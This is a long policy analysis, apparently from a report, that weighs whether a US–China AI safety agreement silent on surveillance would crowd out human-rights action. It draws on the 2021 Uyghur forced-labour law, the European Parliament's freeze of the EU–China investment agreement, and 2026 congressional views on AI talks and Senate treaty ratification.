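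The more dramatic allegation, that Kerry pressed House leaders to hold the bill back, has much weaker support. The Washington Examiner's *Tensions emerge between Biden climate goals and Uyghur forced labor crackdown* reported that Kerry and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, were pressuring Speaker Nancy Pelosi. It quoted Michael Sobolik, a former Republican Senate aide, who said Kerry's faction had won a "turf war". Sobolik was later in close touch with Rubio's office as it campaigned for the bill. Pelosi called the allegation "completely not true". Jim McGovern, the Democrat who had introduced the bill in the House, said that nobody told him to wait and that Kerry, an old friend, never called him about it.

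Other factors also delayed the bill. Nike and Coca-Cola had lobbied against it, and the two chambers disagreed about whether companies should have to disclose links to Xinjiang to investors. House Democrats wanted to pass their own text first to strengthen their negotiating position, and they were busy with Biden's main spending bill and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Still, congressional aides from both parties named the administration's hesitancy and the timing of the November climate summit in Glasgow as main reasons for the delay.

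The bill advanced once the delay became embarrassing. On 1 December Rubio blocked a deal on amendments to the annual defence bill because the deal would have given his forced-labour amendment a vote with no effect. Rogin's column about Sherman's call appeared the next day, and House leaders promised a quick vote. Camp survivors protested outside the House offices on 3 December.

### The dates side by side

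| 2021 | Climate | Forced labour |
|---|---|---|
| June | | US bans imports from Hoshine |
| 7 July | 48 groups ask Biden to put cooperation first | |
| 14 July | | Senate passes the bill |
| Early September | Kerry holds talks in Tianjin | Beijing asks for an end to solar sanctions |
| October | | Sherman urges Merkley to accept a narrower approach |
| 10 November | Glasgow declaration | |
| 8 December | | House passes its version, 428 to 1 |
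| 14 and 16 December | | House, then Senate, passes the final text |
| 23 December | | Biden signs the Act |

The *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021) came six weeks before the Act. In it, the United States and China promised to cooperate on measuring methane and on adding solar power to their grids, and to set up a working group that would meet regularly. China also undertook to draw up a national plan on methane. Both sides supported "effectively enforcing their respective laws on banning illegal imports", but that clause concerns deforestation. Beijing denies that there is forced labour in Xinjiang and would hardly have agreed to extend the clause to solar panels.

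A reporter in Glasgow asked Kerry whether he had raised forced labour in the solar industry during his meetings with Xie. Kerry said that both sides had stated their differences, but added, "My job is to be the climate guy", according to Fox News' *Kerry criticized for response to question about forced labor in China*. Congress had no vote on the declaration, whereas the European Parliament froze an investment agreement with China that year. American legislators who wanted to act on Xinjiang had to use a separate law.

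### What the delay cost

The case gives the displacement claim limited support. Some officials resisted a human-rights law partly for the sake of climate policy, and they probably helped delay it. But the arguments Sherman and Pershing reportedly made were about supply chains and proving which goods were made with forced labour. Neither is on record as saying that the bill would upset Beijing before the Glasgow climate summit. Aides believed that this was a motive, and it is plausible, but much of the resistance would have existed even if China had refused to talk about climate, because the United States would still have wanted the solar panels.

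The delay also postponed the import ban by less than two months. The Senate's July version gave companies 300 days to prepare, so the ban would have begun in May 2022 even if Biden had signed the bill the day it passed the Senate. By December its sponsors had cut the period to 180 days, arguing that companies had already had most of the year to prepare, and the ban began on 21 June 2022. The final Act kept the House's stricter standard of evidence but dropped the disclosure rules because some Republican senators would have blocked them.

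The Act's passage was not guaranteed. Rubio thinks the bill would have died if he had not held up the defence bill, while McGovern says he was sure it would pass. Rubio has an interest in his version, and the 428–1 vote suggests that the House would have acted eventually. Even so, the Act had unusual advantages: sponsors in both parties, a coalition of about 60 organizations, and dozens of Uyghur exiles who met congressional staff online. A less popular measure, such as sanctions on a company that sells cameras to the police, might not survive the same quiet resistance. Defenders of a silent AI agreement can fairly say that a silent climate text did not stop Congress from passing the Act, though passing it took a great deal of outside pressure.

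### How solar panels differ from AI

In the solar case, the abuse lay in how companies produced the goods. Finished panels are not tools of surveillance or detention, so Washington could separate climate policy from repression by buying elsewhere, although this was slow and expensive. Merkley urged the White House to do so by supporting American factories. Some major solar brands began arranging to buy German polysilicon, and the South Korean company Hanwha Qcells announced in May 2022 that it would spend $320 million on production in Georgia.

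With AI, the abuse lies in how the Chinese state uses the technology, so changing suppliers would not end it. An import ban would do little, since the police in Xinjiang do not depend on American customers. Washington controls what the United States sells and shares, such as chips, rented computing power and methods for testing models. Congress could still borrow the Act's central rule and presume that advanced chips sold to buyers in Xinjiang will serve the police unless the seller proves otherwise. This law would not require a clause in an AI agreement, although Beijing might complain about it as it did about Hoshine.

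American officials also have one less reason to look away than in 2021, because an incident channel does not require anything that Uyghurs are forced to make. Their other motive for delay, fear that China would leave the talks, could be stronger. Each country can cut its emissions without the other's permission, and a breakdown in climate talks does not by itself raise them. Under a treaty like MIRI's, each side holds back only while the other does, so officials would have far more to fear from a Chinese threat to leave. Chip companies hoping to sell to China might also lobby against human-rights measures, as Nike and Coca-Cola did in 2021.

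### Enforcement and the climate talks since 2021

How strictly officials would apply the Act remained unsettled after it passed. Louisa Greve told a House hearing that customs had targeted $1.8 billion in goods for detention and examination since the law took effect (*Testimony of Louisa Greve for House Oversight Hearing*). By April 2023, the Act's main sponsors were questioning its enforcement (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, *Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers Seeks Answers from Administration*, 2023). Senators from both parties later warned that China was evading the law by moving Uyghur workers to factories in other regions.

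The complaints have continued under Trump. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna, Moolenaar, Merkley, McGovern, Smith, and Thompson Request Homeland Security Briefing* (2026) records that on 3 September 2026 senior members of both parties wrote to the Department of Homeland Security about reports of "substantially declining detention activity" in high-risk sectors. They asked for figures on polysilicon, among other goods. Fewer detentions could mean that importers have found suppliers that don't use forced labour, but the lawmakers also pointed to continued imports through known transshipment hubs. They did not blame the AI talks. Still, displacement would be easiest to hide in enforcement, because an administration that wanted to please Beijing could inspect fewer shipments without asking Congress to repeal anything.

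Beijing broke off the climate talks in August 2022, about six weeks after the import ban began. Its stated reason was Pelosi's visit to Taiwan; it had tolerated the forced-labour law without ending the talks. The two governments resumed them after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. A dispute over another issue could also interrupt an AI incident channel, even if the agreement left out surveillance.

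## The EU–China investment agreement, frozen by the European Parliament in 2021

The Glasgow climate declaration never came before legislators. Six months earlier, the European Parliament had frozen an agreement with China that did need its consent, the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment (CAI), during a dispute over Xinjiang. The agreement contained only a weak promise on forced labour. Uyghur organizations had objected to that for months, but the Parliament acted only after Beijing had imposed sanctions on some of its members.

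### What the agreement contained

The EU and China announced the agreement on 30 December 2020, after seven years of talks and a final push from Germany (Hong Kong Free Press, *China slams EU's confrontational approach after investment deal blocked*, 2021). Its main purpose was to let European companies compete in China on equal terms. A fact sheet from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, *EU and China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment*, lists rules on disclosing subsidies to service companies and a promise to consult the EU about subsidies that might harm its investors. Emmott (2021) reported in *EU parliament freezes China deal ratification until Beijing lifts sanctions* that the agreement was also meant to cement Beijing's status as a trusted trading partner, the kind of benefit the recognition claim describes.

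Most of the argument was about two conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Convention 29 requires states to suppress forced labour. Convention 105 prohibits its use for political education or as a punishment for political views, which is close to what critics accuse the Chinese authorities of doing in Xinjiang. China had ratified neither convention. *The Labor Provisions in the EU-China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2021) reproduces the clause under which China would make "continued and sustained efforts on its own initiative to pursue ratification". The clause set no deadline, so China could have kept its promise for years without ratifying either convention.

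The Geneva Observer's *EU-China Investment Agreement draws pushback over ILO standards and Human Rights concerns* cites diplomatic sources who said that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, had pressed China to accept language on labour standards so that the agreement could get through the Parliament. If they were right, the prospect of a vote there won a concession from Beijing.

An EU document called the ILO pledge an "unprecedented outcome", according to South China Morning Post's *China-EU investment deal*. *The EU China Comprehensive Agreement on Investment* (2021), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, stressed that the commitment was legally binding but conceded that China would need a long time to change its laws. A European Commission official quoted in South China Morning Post's *EU-China investment treaty* argued that Beijing would find delay harder to justify as time passed, and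 pointed to a ruling that week on labour commitments in the EU's trade agreement with South Korea. But China lacks the independent trade unions and elected parliament that can take up such a ruling in South Korea.

Maria Martin-Prat, the EU's chief negotiator, made a better argument. She said the EU could not end forced labour by relying only on what its partners would promise in a treaty, so it was also looking at measures of its own (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU-China investment agreement*). This is the case for a parallel track, which the EU eventually took when, in 2024, it adopted a ban on products made with forced labour. Unlike the American law, the ban does not presume that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour.

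### What rights groups and Uyghur organizations said

On 12 January 2021, 36 organizations wrote to the EU's institutions with an argument very close to the legitimation objection. Uyghur Human Rights Project's *36 Civil Society Organisations call for stronger human rights safeguards* (2021) lists the World Uyghur Congress, Campaign for Uyghurs, the International Campaign for Tibet and the Human Rights Foundation among the signatories. They wrote that leaving out a human-rights clause "sends a signal" that the EU would seek closer cooperation however severe China's abuses were. This differs slightly from the recognition claim, because the signatories worried about how others would see China and also that Beijing would conclude from the omission that repression would have no consequences in Europe.

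They asked for three things:

- China should ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the core ILO conventions before the EU entered the agreement.
- The agreement should contain a binding human-rights clause, with enforcement and a complaints procedure open to the people affected.
- The EU should be as open as possible about the rest of the negotiation.

The first demand was linkage in its strong form. China signed the covenant in 1998 and has never ratified it, so that condition alone would probably have postponed the agreement indefinitely. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which signed the letter, also wanted to make respect for the fundamental ILO conventions a precondition and pointed out that China bans independent unions. By 9 February the coalition had grown to 49 organizations, according to Hong Kong Watch (2021).

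The World Uyghur Congress, Campaign for Uyghurs and Chinese Human Rights Defenders signed both this appeal and the September 2026 letter to Xi, which did not mention AI. They clearly knew the argument that silence in an agreement does harm. The investment agreement gave them more to campaign with than the AI talks have so far: a text, a link to goods that Uyghurs may have been forced to make, and a Parliament that could refuse its consent.

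Many members of the Parliament were already sceptical. Two weeks before the announcement, the Parliament had adopted a resolution on forced labour that described the abuses in Xinjiang as crimes against humanity. Lau, in *Why labour rights issues may sink the EU-China investment deal*, reported that the Parliament might not approve the agreement because critics thought its labour promises had no means of enforcement.

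### Beijing's sanctions and the vote of 20 May

On 22 March 2021 EU governments imposed sanctions on four officials in Xinjiang and on the Public Security Bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs detention centres there. They did so less than three months after the announcement of an agreement they had pursued for seven years. This is good evidence against the displacement claim, because the governments did not hold back sanctions to protect the agreement.

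Beijing retaliated within moments. *Chinese countersanctions on EU entities and MEPs and MPs* (2021), the European Parliament resolution that froze the agreement, lists the targets as five members of the European Parliament (MEPs), three members of national parliaments, two scholars and four institutions, including the Parliament's human-rights subcommittee and MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Beijing barred the individuals and their families from entering mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and barred them and associated companies and institutions from doing business with China.

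The Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 May by 599 votes to 30, with 58 abstentions. AsiaNews (2021) noted that even the Christian Democrats from Merkel's party voted for it. O'Kane (2021) pointed out in *EU Parliament passes resolution on the “freezing” of the China investment deal* that the resolution was not binding, but the agreement could not take effect without the Parliament's consent.

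In the resolution, the Parliament refused to consider the agreement until China lifted its sanctions. Members added that lifting them would not settle the outcome, and that the Parliament would take human rights in China, including Hong Kong, into account in any later decision on consent. They asked the Commission to use the agreement as leverage for better protection of rights, and demanded that China ratify four ILO conventions, including the two in the agreement.

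Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called China's sanctions a "necessary and justified response" to the EU's measures over Xinjiang, Hong Kong Free Press reported. China Daily also presented them as a response to the EU's listings, made the same day over "so-called human rights violations".

### Why the Parliament stopped the agreement

The resolution gives the counter-sanctions as the reason for the freeze, as did members at the time. Reinhard Bütikofer, a German Green whom Beijing had sanctioned and who chaired the Parliament's China delegation, said the sanctions had to be lifted before the agreement could be sent to the Parliament (Greens/EFA's *China sanctions resolution quote from Reinhard Bütikofer* (2021)). Bermingham reports in *EU-China investment deal on hold as MEPs vote to halt talks* that Bütikofer thought Beijing wanted the agreement badly but had "miscalculated".

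The missing rights commitments had made the agreement controversial but had not stopped it. Human Rights Watch's *European Parliament freezes trade deal China* (2021) reports that members had worried about forced labour, the rushed conclusion and the lack of human-rights protections, but that the counter-sanctions "managed to unite the European Parliament on CAI like nothing else has". Human Rights Watch had an incentive to credit the rights campaign with the freeze, so its judgement is somewhat more credible.

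Beijing's retaliatory sanctions on members of the European Parliament, rather than the objection to the agreement's text, caused the freeze in May 2021. The sanctions would have led to a freeze even if the agreement had contained a strict human-rights clause. Without them, the Parliament would have had to decide whether the labour promises were good enough. It might have rejected the agreement on those grounds, but nobody can say how that vote would have gone.

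Repression still mattered, because the exchange began with European sanctions over Xinjiang, and Beijing punished members for criticizing its conduct there. In a statement published by ALDE Party (2021), Hilde Vautmans, a Belgian liberal, argued that the EU could not claim the moral high ground and go ahead with the agreement while its members were under sanctions "solely for defending human rights".

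The evidence for American pressure is thin. The Global Times accused the Parliament of acting at the behest of the United States to contain China, according to *EU parliament blocks China investment deal over sanctions*, an AFP story published by BSS. In its resolution, the Parliament did ask for closer coordination with Washington on China, but it may simply have agreed with the Americans. European leaders had also concluded the agreement three weeks before Joe Biden took office, so they were not waiting for his approval. Washington's influence was probably indirect, since the United States, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions over Xinjiang alongside the EU that March, which made it easier for the EU to act.

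Doubts about the agreement's economic value appear even less in the documents. No paragraph of the resolution calls it a bad deal. Members did ask for tools the EU could use without Beijing's consent, such as laws against foreign subsidies that distort competition, stricter screening of investment and an instrument against economic coercion. Anyone who thought those would work had less reason to regret the freeze, which may help explain why pro-business members found it easy to support. But this is an inference, and the official case for the agreement was that it would give European companies access to China that they lacked.

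### After the sanctions

China's legislature approved the ratification of both forced-labour conventions in April 2022, while the Parliament's freeze was still in place. Beijing may have hoped to revive the agreement, or may have decided that ratifying would have few consequences. Complaints about forced labour in Xinjiang have continued, so China kept the promise that critics had thought too weak, but did not satisfy them. A stronger demand for ratification would have led to the same result sooner.

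Contacts between the Parliament and the Chinese authorities stayed frozen until 2025, when Beijing lifted its restrictions on the Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *Mepit painottavat vuoropuhelua, reilua kaupankäyntiä ja ihmisoikeuksia EU:n ja Kiinan suhteissa* (2026). On 28 May 2026 members held their first interparliamentary meeting in China since then and raised human rights there, according to the EEAS's *Press Statement* (2026). It is less clear whether Beijing also lifted its sanctions on the national legislators, scholars and think tanks. The 2021 resolution demanded an end to all the Chinese sanctions, so its condition for considering the investment agreement may not yet be met. Nothing suggests that the Commission has tried to revive the agreement.

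The Parliament did not stop criticizing repression in return for renewed contact. The European Parliament's *EP resolutions* lists repeated condemnations since 2025, over Tibet, Hong Kong, Macao and the Swedish publisher Gui Minhai. Several called on EU governments to impose new sanctions. In the Parliament's *Resolution on the new Chinese law on ‘ethnic unity and progress’*, members also asked governments to suspend extradition treaties with China, to protect people in Europe whom the new law might reach.

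The table lists some of these votes alongside others on China and AI. The figures for the 2023 recommendation and the tariff agreement come from HowTheyVote.eu's *EU-China relations* and *EU-China Agreement*.

| Vote in the European Parliament | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on the investment agreement, May 2021 | 599 | 30 | 58 |
| Recommendation on China policy, 2023 | 529 | 47 | 40 |
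| Conviction of Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, January 2026 | 503 | 9 | 100 |
| Consent to a tariff-quota agreement with China, March 2026 | 603 | 3 | 33 |
| China's ethnic-unity law, April 2026 | 439 | 52 | 71 |
| Media freedom in Hong Kong, September 2026 | 459 | 12 | 86 |
| Recommendation on China policy, October 2026 | 454 | 86 | 110 |
| Resolution on AI and EU institutions, November 2026 | 405 | 133 | 60 |

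The tariff-quota agreement, which adjusted the EU's import quotas after Britain left, deserves more notice than it got. The Parliament consented to it almost unanimously, two months after demanding sanctions on Hong Kong officials and a month before condemning the ethnic-unity law. Members evidently don't think that every agreement with China endorses its government, and they will approve a technical text while criticizing Beijing separately.

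The majority for a firm line on China is still large but smaller than in 2021, partly because the 2024 elections changed the Parliament's membership. Its emphasis has also shifted. Vautmans, who led the work on the October 2026 recommendation, now talks first about a trade deficit of almost a billion euros a day, according to Eunews' *China* (2026). The recommendation still calls for pressure over forced labour, Tibet and Xinjiang, and for the release of political prisoners, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts China's economic power as ties hit critical point over Ukraine*.

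### What the Parliament has said about AI and China

Members of the European Parliament have treated AI as an area for cooperation with Beijing. A Foreign Affairs Committee delegation visited Beijing and Shanghai from 21 to 23 July 2026, days after Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. EEAS's *European Parliament Foreign Affairs Committee delegation concludes mission to China* (2026) lists "the responsible governance of AI" and climate action among possible areas of cooperation, and separately reports that the delegation raised concerns about human rights. Neither it nor MLex's *EU lawmakers to discuss trade, security, AI during China visit* (2026) connects AI with human rights, and the delegation does not seem to have mentioned surveillance when it discussed AI.

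In November 2026 the Parliament called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security and society, and wanted the EU to take a leading role. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* mentions no condition about surveillance or China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not address how governments treat their citizens, so members have endorsed a model for AI with the same omission that the objection condemns. Yet in the same resolution they proposed new fundamental rights for Europeans, including a right to clearer information about automated decisions. They have not yet had to decide whether the international agreement should also protect people's rights from AI.

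The Parliament does not appear to have taken a position on the US–China dialogue. The China resolutions it lists for 2025 concern Tibet, raw materials and Gui Minhai, and reports of the October 2026 recommendation do not mention AI talks.

### An AI agreement before the Parliament

An incident channel would probably not need a vote in the Parliament, because it would be either non-binding or purely a security matter. A treaty like MIRI's would almost certainly need one, because its limits on training, research and chip sales would change what companies may do in areas where the Parliament shares the power to legislate.

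If a silent treaty did reach the Parliament, much of the 2021 campaign would return. The organizations that warned the Commission about its "signal" to Beijing could reuse their letter with few changes. They would also have a stronger definition claim than in Washington, because the EU's AI Act already bans some practices that violate people's rights, such as social scoring. In the 2021 resolution, members accused Beijing of trying to redefine human rights until they lost their original meaning, and many would be alert to the same thing happening to "AI safety".

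A treaty could also stall for reasons outside its text, as the investment agreement did in 2021. The Parliament keeps asking EU governments to sanction Chinese and Hong Kong officials. If they did so while a treaty was awaiting consent, and Beijing again retaliated against members, the Parliament might refuse to consider the treaty whether or not it mentioned surveillance. Negotiators could guard against this by having both sides promise not to punish legislators for what they say about the agreement or the other side. Beijing would give up less by making this promise than by accepting any limit on its police, and the promise would protect the treaty better than a vague sentence on rights. Beijing could still break the promise, but in 2025 it lifted its restrictions on the Parliament after no apparent gain from them.

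The Parliament would find it much harder, though, to freeze a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, because the delay would expose members' own voters to the danger. Members could use the investment agreement as leverage because European companies had managed without it before 2021 and could go on doing so. For urgent cases, EU law lets the Parliament and the Council agree on a deadline for consent, and governments can apply some agreements provisionally while they wait. Members who wanted to hold a treaty back until China changed its conduct in Xinjiang would have to explain why Europeans should bear the risk in the meantime.

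The Parliament also could not stop Washington and Beijing from making a treaty between themselves. A European refusal would hurt such a treaty mainly through the chip supply, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. That gives the EU some influence over the text, which it would be best to use early. In 2021 members insisted that the Commission consult them before taking any further step towards signing the investment agreement, but the negotiators had already settled its labour clause.

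A narrow AI treaty would probably win the Parliament's consent if Beijing did not target MEPs. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, says that cooperation with China remains necessary, provided there is reciprocity, fair competition and respect for international commitments (EPP Group's *The only possible policy with China* (2026)). These conditions mostly concern whether China keeps its word, so the group would examine verification most closely. Members concerned about Uyghurs would be more likely to get a separate resolution and demands for European measures than a new treaty clause. In 2021, for example, they asked the EU to stop buying technology used in human-rights abuses.

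## Whether the US Senate would approve an AI agreement that leaves out surveillance

An AI treaty with China would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, a higher bar than it would face in the European Parliament. By the autumn of 2026, dozens of members of Congress had said what they wanted from AI talks with Beijing. Some wanted a treaty and others distrusted the idea, but in the statements described here, none of them gave surveillance inside China as a reason to sign or refuse.

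### What supporters have asked for

On 23 September 2026, as Xi Jinping's state visit began, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Donald Trump. They asked for a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI models, and for Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. According to *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, they also wanted technical ways to check compliance and pointed to nuclear agreements that Washington and Moscow had verified. The long extracts from the letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* do not mention surveillance or human rights.

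The letter still gives the objectors some support. The senators predicted that American and Chinese guardrails "will serve as a standard for how the technology is used worldwide", which is the premise of the definition claim. If they are right, leaving police use out of the guardrails matters much more than it would in an ordinary bilateral deal.

The senators also counted China's testing and registration requirements among existing safeguards, and worried that Beijing might not apply them consistently. But political content is the largest group of risks in China's testing standard for chatbots, so a Chinese dissident would be more worried that Beijing applies the standard thoroughly.

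Five days earlier, 29 House Democrats had written to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists their aims for a "focused and practical" dialogue: shared standards and red lines, a standing crisis channel, limits on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese safety researchers. The published excerpt acknowledges many disagreements between the two countries but does not name them.

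Jim McGovern, who introduced the Uyghur forced-labour bill in the House in 2021, signed the letter. Three days before it went out, he co-hosted the hearing that called for human rights to be on Trump's agenda with Xi. He apparently saw no conflict between pressing for rights in one forum and for a narrow AI dialogue in another. His signature matters more than most because few members of Congress have a stronger record on Uyghurs.

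Some requests were bipartisan. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a House group led by a Democrat and a Republican, asked Trump during the summit for closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. It also asked for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Representatives Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, elected as a Republican, went further and proposed a law.

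Their bill would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate binding, verifiable safeguards with Beijing, IANS reported. It would set up a hotline between the governments and remove legal barriers that keep American safety experts from talking to Chinese ones about defined subjects. It would also give $100 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on how to test AI models. The negotiators would concentrate on four dangers:

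- people losing control of AI systems
- systems that stop serving their intended purposes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- major cyberattacks.

The bill's list does not include surveillance, so the bill would steer American diplomats towards an agreement that leaves it out. Liccardo argued that danger was the reason to talk to China, as it had been with the Soviet Union. "We don't talk to the Chinese because we trust them," he said.

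The bill partly addresses the assistance claim by barring American participants from sharing proprietary technology, sensitive security information or anything that would help a Chinese company copy an American model by training a smaller one on its answers. Liccardo and Kiley evidently wrote these limits to protect American companies. All three might still allow sharing a published technique for making a model refuse dangerous questions, which could be useful to a censor. A fourth limit, on sharing anything with China's police or its internet regulator, would cover that case better.

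Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted the most. In mid-September he called on Trump to negotiate "a comprehensive treaty" with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He compared it with the treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, took a similar position and circulated a letter in September asking Trump to lead work on a global framework, Gold (2026) reported in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*. By November she was telling colleagues that a pause and a ban on superintelligence could not wait until 2027, VOA reported.

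Sanders's comparison leaves out half of the Reagan precedent. Reagan also invited dissidents to the US embassy in Moscow and criticized Soviet repression while he was in the Soviet Union. It is fair to ask a senator who cites the 1987 treaty to support this part of Reagan's agenda as well, and doing so would not weaken an AI agreement.

### What sceptics object to

The news site Semafor asked three senators about the AI dialogue in May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Opinion did not divide neatly by party, and no one quoted mentioned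 repression.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the fullest case against a treaty in a letter to five senior officials, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He accepted that AI belonged on the summit agenda and that companies may be unable to control superintelligent systems. But he rejected agreements modelled on arms control, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party has a long history of deception and that compliance would be harder to monitor than with nuclear weapons. He also thought the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms people at AI research.

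Banks offered a test for deciding what to discuss. It is worth asking China to adopt a policy if that policy would be in America's interest even if America acted alone and China cheated. Company reporting of serious AI incidents would pass, since Washington gains from knowing about them whatever Beijing does. A halt to training like the one in MIRI's draft treaty would fail, because a country that stopped alone would lose its lead. Banks did not consider a promise by both governments to limit police surveillance, but it might pass, at least for Americans who want such limits at home.

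The R Street Institute illustrates the worry about monitoring compliance with two past treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for about a decade, until Japan pulled out in 1934 and built freely while the other members still had navies designed around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and stayed in it while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. AI limits may be harder to verify than naval ones, because inspectors could count battleships, but a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. This argument would apply equally if China had no political prisoners.

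Members of both parties are concerned about theft. In April, Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked nine AI companies how they guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The limits in the Liccardo–Kiley bill respond to the same concern.

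Most members share a concern about keeping the American lead in AI. In November 2025 the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton proposed a resolution on keeping American "primacy" in AI and restricting China's access to advanced chips (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, 2025). At a hearing in June 2026, both parties supported keeping the lead (Quaggin, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, 2026). Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the September summit while saying that the United States must continue to lead.

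Senators can want the US to lead in AI and still support an agreement. On the day the Van Hollen letter went out, Elizabeth Warren, who had signed it, stood beside Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and demanded tighter controls on chips for China. She and her colleagues appear to want limits on dangerous models and American superiority in everything else. Beijing may not accept that combination, but it has a logic, since the chip controls slow China down if the talks fail.

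The table sorts the concerns that members have raised about AI and China.

| Concern | Members who have raised it | What might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of Beijing | Blumenthal, Banks | Measures worth taking even if China cheats |
| Verification | Banks as an objection; Van Hollen's group as a requirement | Inspections and technical checks |
| Theft of technology | Blumenthal, Banks, Grassley, Liccardo, Kiley | Limits on what Americans share |
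| Losing the lead | Banks, Daines, Coons, Cotton, Schumer | Chip controls |
| Repression | None, in connection with an AI agreement | A clause, or separate measures |

Fear of losing the lead is the most widely shared concern, though members usually raise it in arguments over chips. Distrust of Beijing is the most common argument against an agreement itself, and the objections about verification and theft are versions of it. A surveillance clause would not address any of the concerns in the first four rows. Someone who thinks Beijing cheats would expect it to cheat on that clause too.

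Opponents of an AI agreement sometimes cite China's repression as evidence that it would break one. In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, the foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns includes the "barbarous treatment of Uyghurs" in a list of subjects that Beijing has lied about, along with COVID-19, spy balloons and carbon emissions. He does not make the legitimation objection, which holds that an agreement would help China run its Uyghur camps. In a Senate debate, a senator making one of these arguments could easily sound as if he were making the other.

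### Human rights as a separate subject

Senators did raise Chinese repression around the summits of 2026. After the May summit, ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen, issued a joint statement, reproduced in the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*. They complained that Trump had gained nothing on human rights, among other things, and warned that AI talks must not weaken American leverage, according to Traders Union's *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats criticize Trump-Xi summit over Taiwan, trade and AI*. Four months later, Van Hollen asked Trump for an AI agreement, and the published extracts contain no request on rights.

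IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* describes a September letter in which Grassley, the Republican Ted Budd and the Democrat Tim Kaine asked Trump to press Xi to release imprisoned pastors and members of religious minorities. The letter cited the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetan Buddhists. Seven other senators signed it, including Lankford, the Republican who had welcomed the AI dialogue in May. Like McGovern, Lankford supports both causes and has not made one depend on the other.

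The second effort was a resolution by Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, condemning China's intimidation of critics abroad, including in the United States. It had sponsors from both parties and had cleared committee, but Republican senators blocked it while Xi was in the country. Merkley said this sent the wrong message. IANS does not report the Republicans' reasons, but if they were trying to avoid embarrassing Trump's guest, this is a clear case of displacement. The summit covered tariffs, farm goods and Iran as well as AI, so the AI talks were at most a small part of what they might have been protecting.

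The members' silence about surveillance in the AI talks does not prove that they would accept a treaty that leaves it out. They were reacting to plans for a dialogue and a hotline, which commit the United States to very little. In 2021 the House passed its Uyghur forced-labour bill with only one member against, so the concern exists, and a treaty text might prompt members to raise it. Members who opposed a treaty for other reasons would also find repression a respectable argument to add.

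### Counting to 67

Seventeen senators signed Van Hollen's letter to the president, 50 fewer than the 67 votes a treaty needs if every senator votes. Adding Sanders, and counting Lankford's and Kim's friendly remarks as votes, brings the total to 20. That count is generous, because signing the letter does not commit a senator to a text that does not yet exist.

Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats held 47, including two independents who sit with them. Even with all 47 Democratic votes, a treaty would have needed 20 Republicans, and Blumenthal's doubts suggest that it could not have counted on all 47. The new Senate sits from January 2027. Each seat the Democrats take from the Republicans lowers the number of Republican votes needed by one, so a gain of five, which would be a good result for the party, would still leave a treaty needing 15 Republicans.

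Those Republicans would be much easier to find if a Republican president had signed the treaty, as Reagan did with the missile treaty of 1987. But Trump has shown no wish to sign one. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and at the November summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His party has mostly followed him. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* notes that Josh Hawley of Missouri, who wants to make AI companies pay for harm their agents cause, differs from many Republican colleagues, who emphasize competition with China. Even Hawley's proposals concern American companies and do not include a treaty.

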